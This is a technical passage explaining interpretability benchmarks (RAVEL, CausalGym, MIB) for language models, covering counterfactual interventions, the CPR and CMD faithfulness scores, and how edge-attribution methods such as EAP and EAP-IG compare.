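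Some attributes also depend on each other in the world. If a swap moves Paris to Japan and the model then places it in Asia, the answers are consistent, but the country feature loses Iso points. Many time-zone answers begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so changing the continent can easily change them too.

The feature's size and location also affect the scores. Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. RAVEL reports each method at its best layer, which avoids penalising a method for a poor choice of layer, but the ranking applies only to the single token position searched. MIB later included the country, continent and language of cities as one of its tasks.

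### CausalGym: one grammatical feature at a time

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests interpretability methods on English grammar. Each of its 29 tasks consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and call for different next words. For example, "The guard behind the managers" should continue with "is", and "The guards behind the managers" with "are". Other tasks involve pronouns, words such as "any" that need a negative context, and sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. Arora and colleagues adapted 28 of the tasks from SyntaxGym, an existing test collection. SyntaxGym had fewer than 50 items per test, so they turned its sentences into templates that can generate hundreds of pairs.

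They used nine Pythia models, a family of language models that saw the same training data in the same order, with sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Every method had to propose a single direction in the residual stream, and the experimenter swapped the value along it using the DAS formula with *k* = 1. The methods therefore differed only in how they chose the direction:

- DAS trains it to produce the source sentence's next word.
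- A linear probe uses the direction that best classifies the two kinds of sentence.
- Difference-in-means subtracts the average vector of one kind from that of the other.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that difference for the spread of the vectors.
- PCA and *k*-means look for structure in the vectors without using the labels.
- A random direction serves as a baseline.

The effect measure is a log odds-ratio. If *b* is the base sentence, y_b its correct next word and y_s the correct next word for the source, the measure is

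log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b) / p*(y_b | b) ]

where p is the model's probability before the swap and p* its probability afterwards. Suppose "is" starts out four times as probable as "are", and after the swap "are" is four times as probable as "is". The ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and its natural logarithm is about 2.8. If the swap has no effect, the measure is 0. Arora and colleagues took the best position in each layer and averaged over the layers.

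DAS came first on every model, followed by the probe and difference-in-means. On the largest model it scored 9.95, against 3.42 for the probe, 2.91 for difference-in-means, 1.87 for *k*-means, 1.81 for PCA, 0.27 for LDA and 0.01 for a random direction.

These scores measure the change a swap causes and have no equivalent of Iso. The paired sentences differ in only one feature, so the test does not penalise a direction that would also disturb other features.

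A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that DAS did more than find the grammatical feature. On the smallest model, a one-dimensional DAS swap had an average effect of 3.94, compared with only 1.40 for replacing the whole vector. In one task, the model has to choose between "ever" and "never" after a sentence that begins with "No consultant" or "The consultant". The model was right only 38% of the time, and swapping the whole vector had almost no effect (0.10), so the model hardly distinguished the two sentences. The DAS swap still had an effect of 5.50. DAS had found a direction that pushed the output towards one word or the other, whether or not the model normally used that direction for the task.

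### The "dog" and "give" control

CausalGym replaces the correct next words with arbitrary ones to measure a method's ability to create links that the model hasn't learned. In the pronoun task, sentences about John normally continue with "he" and sentences about Jane with "she". The control version keeps the same sentences but changes the targets to "dog" and "give", which the model has no reason to link to a person's gender. If a swap can still control which of the two words is more probable, the method has imposed the link.

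The idea comes from research on probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) defined control tasks, which a probe can learn only without help from the structure of the model's representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. CausalGym subtracts log odds-ratios in the same way, then chooses the best position in each layer.

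| Pythia model | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity | Difference-in-means: effect | Difference-in-means: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 2.23 | 2.34 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 2.99 | 3.48 | 4.08 | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

DAS kept its lead only on the three smallest models. The probe ranked first on models with 160 million parameters or more, and DAS fell to third, behind difference-in-means, on those with 1.4 billion or more. On the largest model, DAS lost about three quarters of its score.

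The probe loses nothing because its training does not use the model's output. Changing the words to "dog" and "give" leaves the two groups of sentences unchanged, so the probe finds the same direction. DAS trains on the output, so it can learn a new direction that favours the new words. Arora and colleagues conclude that this access to the output probably explains much of DAS's advantage.

Subtracting the control score is only a rough correction. It is too harsh if DAS can create a link between gender and "dog" but still uses the model's own gender feature when one is available, which may be the case. It can also be too lenient, as in the "ever" and "never" task, where DAS still had a selectivity of 1.13 on the smallest model, compared with 0.12 for a whole-vector swap. Selectivity is more useful for showing that a high effect score needs checking than for giving a final ranking of the methods.

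Ordinary tuning also changed the scores. On the smallest model, the effect of DAS rose from 1.63 to 3.91 when Arora and colleagues raised its learning rate from the value in earlier work to the one they adopted. For models above 70 million parameters, they trained two versions of the probe and reported the better one.

The methods gave more similar results for where a feature is than for how strongly a swap could change the output. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Arora and colleagues traced how a negative subject leads to "any" in sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The information moves from the start of the sentence to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" and finally to "landed". The effects measured with DAS were larger throughout, but DAS and the probe largely located the feature at the same words in each layer.

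## What the two tracks of MIB share, and what each asks for

MIB (Mueller et al., ICML 2025) tests both circuit methods and variable methods, whereas InterpBench tests only circuit methods, and RAVEL and CausalGym test only variable methods. MIB's two tracks share most of their tasks, models and input pairs.

### Two familiar tasks and two newer ones

| Task | Example | Answer | Training examples | Examples in each test set |
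|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | After Nick and John went to the car dealership, Nick offered a nail to | John | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | 91 | 34,400 (addition), 17,400 (subtraction) | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | A box is brown. What color is a box? A. black B. white C. gray D. brown | D | 110 | 50 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Which of these conducts electricity best? A. wood B. glass C. copper D. rubber | C | 2,251 (Easy), 1,119 (Challenge) | 1,188 (Easy), 586 (Challenge) |

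The IOI and MCQA examples differ slightly from MIB's own. The ARC question is invented but follows the format of the real ones, which cover grade-school science and come in an Easy and a Challenge set. The arithmetic task uses numbers of up to two digits and six ways of phrasing the sum. The variable track also includes the city questions from RAVEL.

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not. There were only a few papers on the internals of models answering multiple-choice questions, and none on ARC. If everyone develops methods on the same tasks, the methods may improve on those tasks without improving in general, and new tasks offer some check on that. MCQA and ARC will become less useful for this as more people tune their methods on MIB.

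MCQA and ARC also make a useful pair. An MCQA prompt contains the fact needed to answer it, so the model only has to find the matching option and give its letter. ARC has the same format but also requires some knowledge of science.

### Which models can do the tasks

Both tracks use four language models with public weights. Mueller and colleagues first measured how often each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, always taking its highest-scoring token.

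| Model | Parameters | IOI | MCQA | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |

There is little point in looking for the mechanism behind a skill that the model lacks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, gives the threshold for including a task as 75% accuracy. The table does not quite match this rule, since the benchmark includes Llama-3.1 on IOI and Gemma-2 on addition (65%), both of which fall below the threshold. Llama-3.1 may be included on IOI because Mueller and colleagues also measured accuracy by whether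 the model ranks the right option above the others, which is easier than producing it freely. That measure does not apply to arithmetic, so it does not explain why Gemma-2 is included on addition.

The rule makes coverage uneven. The circuit track uses eleven of the twenty possible model-task pairs, if addition and subtraction count as one task and the two ARC sets as two. GPT-2 small appears only for IOI. Llama-3.1 is the only model with circuit scores for arithmetic or ARC Challenge, so a method that does well on those tasks may just suit Llama-3.1.

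All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and the others from 2024. The strongest models now finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Every answer in MIB is a name, a letter, a number or a short fact, given without written reasoning. Mueller and colleagues accept that any choice of models and tasks will be incomplete in such a fast-moving field. Their results cannot show whether the same methods would perform best on a large model working through a long problem.

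The circuit track has a fifth model, the small transformer with a known IOI circuit. A perfect method would have an AUROC of 1 on it, but nobody knows the best possible score on the other four. Because its edges are known, researchers can also check whether a method has missed part of the circuit, which is hard to do in an ordinary language model.

### How the paired sentence changes the IOI question

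Every example in MIB comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. Each IOI sentence has eight, and five of them are enough to show how much the choice of counterfactual matters. The sentences in this table differ only in their three names.

| Version | Names, in order | Answer | Repeated name | Where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nick, John, Nick | John | Nick | first |
| Last name changed | Nick, John, John | Nick | John | second |
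| Opening names swapped | John, Nick, Nick | John | Nick | second |
| Both changes | John, Nick, John | Nick | John | first |
| New names | Max, Fred, Max | Fred | Max | first |
| Third name added | Nick, John, Bob | none | none | none |

The circuit track uses the version with the final name changed. The evaluator runs the model on the original sentence, but gives everything outside the proposed circuit the values it has on "Nick, John, John". Those values push the model towards "Nick", and the circuit has to keep the answer at "John". The first two names are the same in both sentences, so a component that only records them has nearly the same value in both, and leaving it out of the circuit has little effect on the answer.

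If the evaluator used the version with new names instead, the components outside the circuit would carry "Max" and "Fred", so the circuit would have to supply "Nick" and "John" itself. It could leave out a component that only records whether the repeated name came first or second, because that is the same in both sentences. A researcher using this version is largely studying how the names reach the output, whereas changing the last name tests how the model chooses between two names. The best circuit may therefore differ between the two versions, even though the model and the original sentence are the same.

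If entrants could choose their own counterfactuals, their scores would measure different things. MIB's counterfactuals also differ from those behind the best-known IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Those sentences have no right answer, whereas MIB's circuit score requires one because it compares the logits of the original and counterfactual answers. A method could therefore do well in MIB without returning the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found.

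The variable track uses three versions, with the last name changed, the opening names swapped, or both. Together, these separate the identity of the repeated name from its position, because swapping the opening names changes only the position and making both changes alters only the identity. If a feature holds only the position, replacing it with its value from the version with both changes, "John, Nick, John", should have no effect. If the answer moves towards "Nick", the feature probably carries some of the identity as well.

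The other tasks have similar sets of counterfactuals. Arithmetic has seven, including some that change a single digit, though the main comparisons mostly use two new random numbers. MCQA has versions that move the correct option, replace the labels A to D with other letters or numbers, or change the object or its colour. ARC has only versions that change the order and labels of the options, because its questions don't share a template in which words can be swapped.

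### Private test sets and leaderboards

Each of the four shared tasks has a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set and a private one. Entrants can test a method on the public data as often as they like. To get an official score, they must upload their results to one of two leaderboards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and the organisers run the private test. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), limited submissions to two a week, which makes it harder to improve a score by repeated guessing.

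The private data protects best against overfitting in the IOI task. Mueller and colleagues split the sentence templates, first names, objects and places into four separate groups, one for each set of data, so a circuit that worked only for particular names would fail on the private sentences. The private arithmetic questions can only be new pairs of numbers from the same range. In every task, the private examples use the same kind of counterfactual as the public ones, and entrants already have the models. The private sets can therefore show that a method is overfitted to particular examples, but not that it works only on these tasks and models.

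MCQA's private set also has only 50 questions, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by two percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

### The same sum in each track

A pair of sums from MIB shows how the tracks differ. The original is 27 + 64 = 91, and the counterfactual is 24 + 64 = 88. Adding the ones digits produces a carry in the original (7 + 4 = 11) but not in the counterfactual (4 + 4 = 8).

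In the circuit track, the evaluator runs the model on 27 + 64 but gives everything outside the circuit its values from 24 + 64. The circuit succeeds if the model still favours 91 by as much as before. In the variable track, the evaluator replaces only the features that supposedly hold the carry, using their values from 24 + 64, which has no carry. Adding 27 and 64 without the carry gives 81, so the features succeed if the model answers 81.

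The answer 81 is informative because it is the right answer to neither sum. MIB's list also includes 21 + 60 as a counterfactual for 27 + 64. That sum has no carry either, but its answer is 81, so a swap that copied the whole answer from one run to the other would look like a swap of the carry.

| | Circuit track | Variable track |
|---|---|---|
| What the entrant receives | A model, a task and paired inputs | The same, plus a high-level causal model and the variable to find |
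| What the entrant submits | An importance score for every node or edge, or nine circuits with at most 0.1% to 50% of the edges | A featuriser, its inverse, the features matched to the variable, and the token positions where they apply |
| What the evaluator changes | Everything outside the circuit | The matched features in one hidden vector |
| What counts as success | The output stays close to the full model's, preferably with a small circuit | The output changes as the causal model predicts |
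| What the researcher assumes beforehand | That the chosen components are sensible units, and that the counterfactual and score capture the task | That the model uses something like the proposed variable, and that the features can be found in the places searched |

A researcher can use a circuit method without any idea of how the model adds. They still have to decide what to treat as a component and which behaviour to measure, but a list of edges is a valid entry even if nobody knows what the edges do. Arad and colleagues describe the usual procedure as scoring all the components and then selecting some of them. If an entrant submits scores, the organisers build a circuit of each size from the top-ranked components.

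The variable track starts with a hypothesised causal model, and each entry covers a particular variable in a particular network. For example, mib-bench's *mib-causalvariable-example*, a sample entry published by the organisers, covers one variable of the MCQA task in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues mostly chose causal models for which earlier research had found some evidence, but acknowledge that a given network may not contain them in exactly that form. If every method fails to find the carry variable when a network adds numbers, the low scores alone don't show whether the methods are poor or the network adds without a separate carry. Each score also covers only one variable, so a success does not confirm the rest of the algorithm.

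### Why there is no overall ranking

The two kinds of method return different objects. A circuit consists of heads and edges, but it does not separate the quantities inside a head's output. A circuit that includes the S-Inhibition Heads, for instance, still leaves position and identity mixed together. A featuriser might separate them perfectly, but it would not show which heads wrote the information or which heads read it next. Mueller and colleagues point out that the output of DAS, for example, cannot be used directly to find a circuit.

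The scores have no common scale either. For most tasks, the variable track reports interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interventions with the predicted result. The circuit track reports two areas based on faithfulness at many circuit sizes. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, whereas CMD rewards circuits that match the model, including its weaknesses. Anyone who combined the two tracks' scores would have to decide how many points of interchange intervention accuracy a smaller circuit is worth, and the overall winner would depend on that decision.

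Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". In their view, a central aim of at least part of mechanistic interpretability is to locate mechanisms and concepts precisely and confirm them by intervention. MIB scores methods almost entirely on this. Neither track gives credit for a clear explanation of what a head does. Arad and colleagues also note that they did not compare how much computation the methods need.

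Separate tracks also have a drawback, because the two problems affect each other. A researcher might find a better circuit by splitting an MLP block's output into SAE features and treating each feature as a node. The best featuriser may depend on whether the researcher wants to build a circuit from its features or change one variable. Mueller and colleagues separated the problems to make evaluation cleaner, and left it to future work to score methods that find both the units and the connections between them.

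## MIB's circuit track: scoring a method over many circuit sizes

A circuit method usually ranks edges, and the researcher decides how many to keep. That choice affects any comparison at a single size, because one method may find the few strongest edges first while another needs thousands of edges before its circuit matches the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore score each method on a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to the whole model, and compute two areas from the series.

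### The faithfulness ratio

Both areas start from the logit difference *m*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer, averaged over the test examples. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its value from the counterfactual input. The empty circuit gives the output that the model gives on the counterfactual, so m(∅) is normally negative.

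In an example with invented figures, the full model's logit for "John" is 3 higher than its logit for "Nick" on the IOI sentence with the names Nick, John, Nick, and 3 lower on the counterfactual with Nick, John, John. A circuit whose logit for "John" is 1.5 higher on the original sentence then has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.75. If the circuit's logit for "John" is 6 higher, its faithfulness is (6 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 1.5.

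Values above 1 are common because some components make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. On the original sentence, they lower the logit of "John". If a circuit leaves them out, the evaluator gives them their counterfactual values, and they lower the logit of "Nick" instead. The circuit then favours "John" more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can also score below 0 if it keeps the harmful edges and leaves out the helpful ones.

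*Query Circuits* (2025) rewrites the distance of faithfulness f from 1 as the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, divided by the gap between the model's scores on the original and counterfactual inputs. The same error in logits therefore counts for more when the model's scores on the two inputs are close. Both gaps are averages over a dataset, so a circuit that is too strong on half the sentences and too weak on the other half can still have a faithfulness of 1.

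### Performing the task well or matching the model

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different goals. Someone who wants the parts of a model that help it do a task should welcome a score of 1.5. Someone who wants to explain what the model does should count it as an error, since the circuit omits something that holds the real model back. They therefore define one area for each goal:

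CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and C_k is the circuit with at most a fraction *k* of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with faithfulness, even above 1. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so values of 0.7 and 1.3 incur the same penalty.

In practice the evaluator measures f at ten sizes: 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, then 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and finally 1. Size 1 is the whole model, where faithfulness is always 1, so entrants submit only the other nine circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) writes out the sums that approximate the integrals. They use the trapezoidal rule, in which each of the nine intervals between neighbouring sizes adds its width times the average of the values at its two ends.

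Suppose a method has f = 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.0 at sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. From size 0.1 upward, the sums are:

| Interval | Width | Average f | Added to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.330 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.9 | | 0.97 | | 0.17 |

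A method that matched the model exactly at all four sizes would have a CPR of 0.90 and a CMD of 0 over this range. The method in the example has a higher CPR because its overshoot at size 0.5 outweighs its weak circuit at size 0.1.

### How much each size counts

Half of the integration range lies above size 0.5, where the evaluator measures only the full model. In the trapezoidal sum, the full model has a weight of 0.25, the circuit with half the edges has 0.40, and the circuit with a fifth of the edges has 0.20. The six circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of about 0.07.

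These weights explain the score of a random ranking. A random half of the edges still contains many paths from input to output, but it breaks most of the multi-step paths that the task depends on, so a circuit of that size may do almost nothing for the task. If f is 0 at every size up to 0.5 and 1 for the full model, the range up to 0.5 adds 0.50 to CMD and the rest adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. CPR is only 0.25, all of it from the range above 0.5. MIB's random baseline has a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on every language model and task. A CMD of 0.68 would require a faithfulness of only about 0.17 at half the edges.

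A method can also get a low CMD from circuits too large for anyone to read. If its circuits recover none of the model's performance with fewer than a fifth of the edges, but match the model perfectly from that size on, its CMD is 0.15. In GPT-2 small, a fifth of the edges is more than 6,000.

Small differences in CMD are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose one method's circuits do nothing below 5% of the edges and match the model from there on, while another method's circuits do nothing below 2% and match it from there on. The second method finds a circuit less than half as large, but its CMD is only 0.02 lower. Overshooting the model by 5% in the circuit with half the edges would raise a method's CMD by the same amount.

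*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the method that is worse at finding small circuits scores better on both measures. It compares two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward. The other recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components and then overshot, yet it had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD (0.05 against 0.06).

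Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit above 1. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the model therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. On this measure the early ranking scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.59. The logarithmic scale is also a choice, and it suits researchers who want a circuit small enough to study by hand. MIB's linear scale is harder to justify for that purpose, but it tests whether a method has found the weaker edges needed to reproduce the model's full behaviour.

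### Counting edges when a method returns nodes

Some methods rank whole heads and MLP blocks, and others rank single neurons, which in MIB means single dimensions of a component's output vector. To put them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues define a weighted edge count:

size of C = sum over all edges (u, v) in C of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

N_u is the set of neurons in component *u*, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge counts as 1 if all the neurons in the component it comes from are in the circuit, and as 0.25 if a quarter of them are. Dividing the total by the number of possible edges gives the share *k*. Including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

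Under this rule, a single node can add hundreds of edges to a circuit. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, one to each of the 12 MLP blocks and one to the output. If the task uses only five of them, an edge method can include just those five, while a node method has to include all 409. That is about 1.3% of the model's edges, which is more than MIB's four smallest circuit sizes allow.

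The results for node attribution patching (NAP), a gradient method that scores nodes, fit such a penalty. In the tables of Arad and colleagues, its CPR is between 0.26 and 0.30 in seven of the eleven combinations of task and model, almost exactly the score for circuits that do nothing until they include the whole model. But on MCQA with Llama-3.1, the more accurate version of NAP has a CPR of 1.87, far above the 1.05 of the corresponding edge method. So counting edges doesn't always make node methods score lower than edge methods, though the private MCQA set has only 50 questions.

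The penalty is reasonable if the aim is to identify which connections matter, because a node circuit doesn't show this, but it is less reasonable for testing whether a method has found the right heads.

### From exact patching to learned masks

Exact edge patching replaces one edge's value with its counterfactual value, records the drop in *m*, restores the edge and moves on to the next. Unlike ACDC, it tests every edge with the rest of the model intact. It needs one run per edge for each pair of inputs, so the running time grows quickly with model size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes to patch the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1 one at a time on their slowest task. At that rate, patching the model's roughly 1.6 million edges would take more than three months.

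Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these drops at once. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the estimate is

score = (z_u − z′_u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

where z_u is the output of component *u* on the original input and z′_u its output on the counterfactual. The first factor measures how far the patch would move the signal, and the gradient measures how strongly *m* responds to a small move. A positive score means that the edge supports the right answer. For each pair, EAP needs two forward runs and one backward run to compute the gradients, however many edges there are.

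The estimate fails where the response isn't a straight line. Suppose *m* rises from 0 to 2 as a signal *x* goes from 0 to 2, then stays flat, and that *x* is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers *m* by 2, but the gradient at *x* = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which replace the single gradient with the average gradient at several points between the two inputs. With five points at *x* = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at two. The average is therefore 0.6 and the score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true drop.

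MIB tests two versions of EAP-IG, which differ in what they blend between the two inputs. EAP-IG-inputs blends the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the model then recomputes everything that follows. With five steps, it takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model. It repeats the blending at different places in the network, so it requires more runs than EAP-IG-inputs.

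Information flow routes, a 2024 method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, scores each edge by how much its vector contributes to the receiving component's input, which is a sum of vectors written by earlier components. It needs only one forward run and uses no gradients or counterfactuals. But an edge can score highly because it supplies most of a head's input, even if it doesn't affect the choice between "John" and "Nick".

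Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson introduced together with optimal ablation, learns a mask over the edges by adjusting a probability for each one. It repeatedly runs the model with some edges intact, some ablated and some partially ablated. Gradient descent raises the probability of edges that help preserve the model's output, while a penalty favours small circuits. Training takes many forward and backward passes, but it tests each edge with different sets of other edges ablated.

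Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution methods, the family of EAP and EAP-IG, and learned masks perform best on the circuit track.

### One set of scores, two series of circuits

On IOI with Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. No single series of circuits can have both scores, because CMD can't be lower than the distance between CPR and 1. If CPR is 3.20, f is on average 2.20 above 1, so the area between its curve and the line at 1 must be at least 2.20.

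CPR and CMD are computed on different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues ranked the edges by signed score, which put edges that work against the right answer last. For CMD, they ranked them by absolute value, which put a strongly harmful edge before a weakly helpful one. Suppose, for example, that a model has four edges, which contribute 3, 2, −2.5 and 0.5 to the logit difference. The contributions are additive, so the full model scores 3, and the empty circuit scores 0.

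| Edges kept | f, ranked by signed score | f, ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Circuits built from the signed ranking overshoot the model until they have to include the harmful edge. The absolute ranking puts that edge second, which hurts at first but brings the circuit closer to the model once the edge worth 2 is added.

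The CPR of 3.20 is an extreme case of the first pattern. Since the full model always contributes 0.25 to the score, the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of nearly 4. With the invented IOI figures above, a circuit with a faithfulness of 4 gives "John" a 21-logit lead, compared with 3 in the full model. A researcher would learn little about how Gemma-2 chooses the name from such a circuit alone.

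Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, observe that ranking by absolute value can select too many negative edges and so make the circuit less faithful. They also find that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on one sample of the training data and a negative score on another. Later entries to MIB improved on the baselines partly by changing the selection rule.

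Plain EAP shows how much this rule matters. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, its CPR is 0.26, about what a useless ranking would get, but its CMD is 0.15, far better than random. Both scores come from the same gradients. This may be because EAP identifies many of the important edges but gets some of their signs wrong, which would harm only the signed ranking.

### Which version of EAP comes first

The next table compares EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG on the private test sets, using figures from Arad and colleagues. All three methods use counterfactual activations. The three numeric columns give CMD, where lower is better, and the last column names the method with the highest CPR.

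| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Lowest CMD | Highest CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | all tied | inputs (1.85) |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | activations | inputs, activations (1.63) |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | activations | inputs (3.20) |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | all tied | inputs (2.08) |
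| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | inputs, activations | inputs (0.99) |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | activations | inputs (1.16) |
| MCQA | Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | inputs | inputs (1.64) |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | EAP | inputs (1.05) |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | all tied | activations (1.70) |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | EAP, inputs | inputs (1.04) |
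| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | EAP | inputs (0.98) |

No method is best overall on CMD. EAP-IG-activations leads alone in three rows, EAP in two and EAP-IG-inputs in one, and the other five rows are ties. Many of the gaps are 0.01 and the scores have no error bars, so these narrow leads are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

A few differences are large enough to take seriously. EAP does much worse than the others on IOI with Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG-activations does well on IOI but falls far behind on ARC's science questions with Llama-3.1. Someone who tested only on IOI would therefore have chosen EAP-IG-activations, whereas testing only on ARC with Llama-3.1 would have led them to the method that needs the least compute of the three.

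CPR ranks the methods much more clearly. EAP-IG-inputs leads alone in nine of the eleven rows and shares the lead in another. Someone looking for components that raise task performance has good reason to start with it, at least on these models. But this doesn't make it the best method for explaining the model, since much of its lead on IOI comes from circuits that overshoot the full model's performance.

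The methods rank differently again in the column for the small IOI model, which has known edges and was trained as in InterpBench. This column reports AUROC, so higher is better.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |

EAP-IG-inputs, which leads on CPR, comes last among the real methods. It also scores slightly below EAP, although Gupta and colleagues found EAP clearly the worst of five methods on their sixteen models. One small network is too little evidence to tell which comparison is right. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence. By this measure, all these methods still find far more true edges than chance would.

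### Using the same ablation twice

A discovery method can score edges with the same counterfactual values that the evaluator uses, or with another ablation, such as mean activations. With EAP, counterfactual values gave a lower CMD than mean values in all eleven rows. The CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with mean values on IOI with GPT-2 small, and 0.04 and 0.22 on ARC Easy with Gemma-2. Counterfactual values also gave better CPR scores in nine of the eleven rows.

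This is because an edge's score depends on the ablation used to compute it. Mean ablation estimates what happens when the edge's signal changes to its average, while counterfactual ablation estimates what happens when the edge starts to carry evidence for "Nick". MIB's test makes only the second change. Mean ablation would therefore rank an edge too low if its average value is harmless but its counterfactual value strongly favours the wrong name, and leaving that edge out would hurt the circuit's performance on the test.

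Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method of substituting the least harmful constant, illustrates the same point. EAP with optimal ablation has a CMD of 0.30 on IOI with GPT-2 small, ten times that of EAP with counterfactual ablation. But on the model with known edges, where the score does not depend on running an ablated circuit, mean and optimal ablation do slightly better than counterfactual ablation.

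MIB shows that counterfactual ablation finds circuits that score better when they are also tested with counterfactual ablation. That advantage is real for a researcher who intends to use the same test, but a test that patched in averages might well rank the methods differently. It is therefore risky to conclude from MIB that counterfactual ablation finds better circuits in general.

### When the approximation beats the exact measurement

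EAP and EAP-IG only estimate the result of exact patching, so we would expect exact patching to score best wherever it is computationally feasible. Arad and colleagues list exact patching's CPR for three combinations, all on the two smallest models.

| Task and model | Exact edge patching | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 0.26 |
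| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.85 |

Exact patching beats EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 small but loses to it in both tests on Qwen-2.5. Exact patching measures exactly what happens when one edge is changed and all the others are left intact. The benchmark instead measures what happens when at least half of the edges are ablated together, and in the smallest circuit 99.9% of them are.

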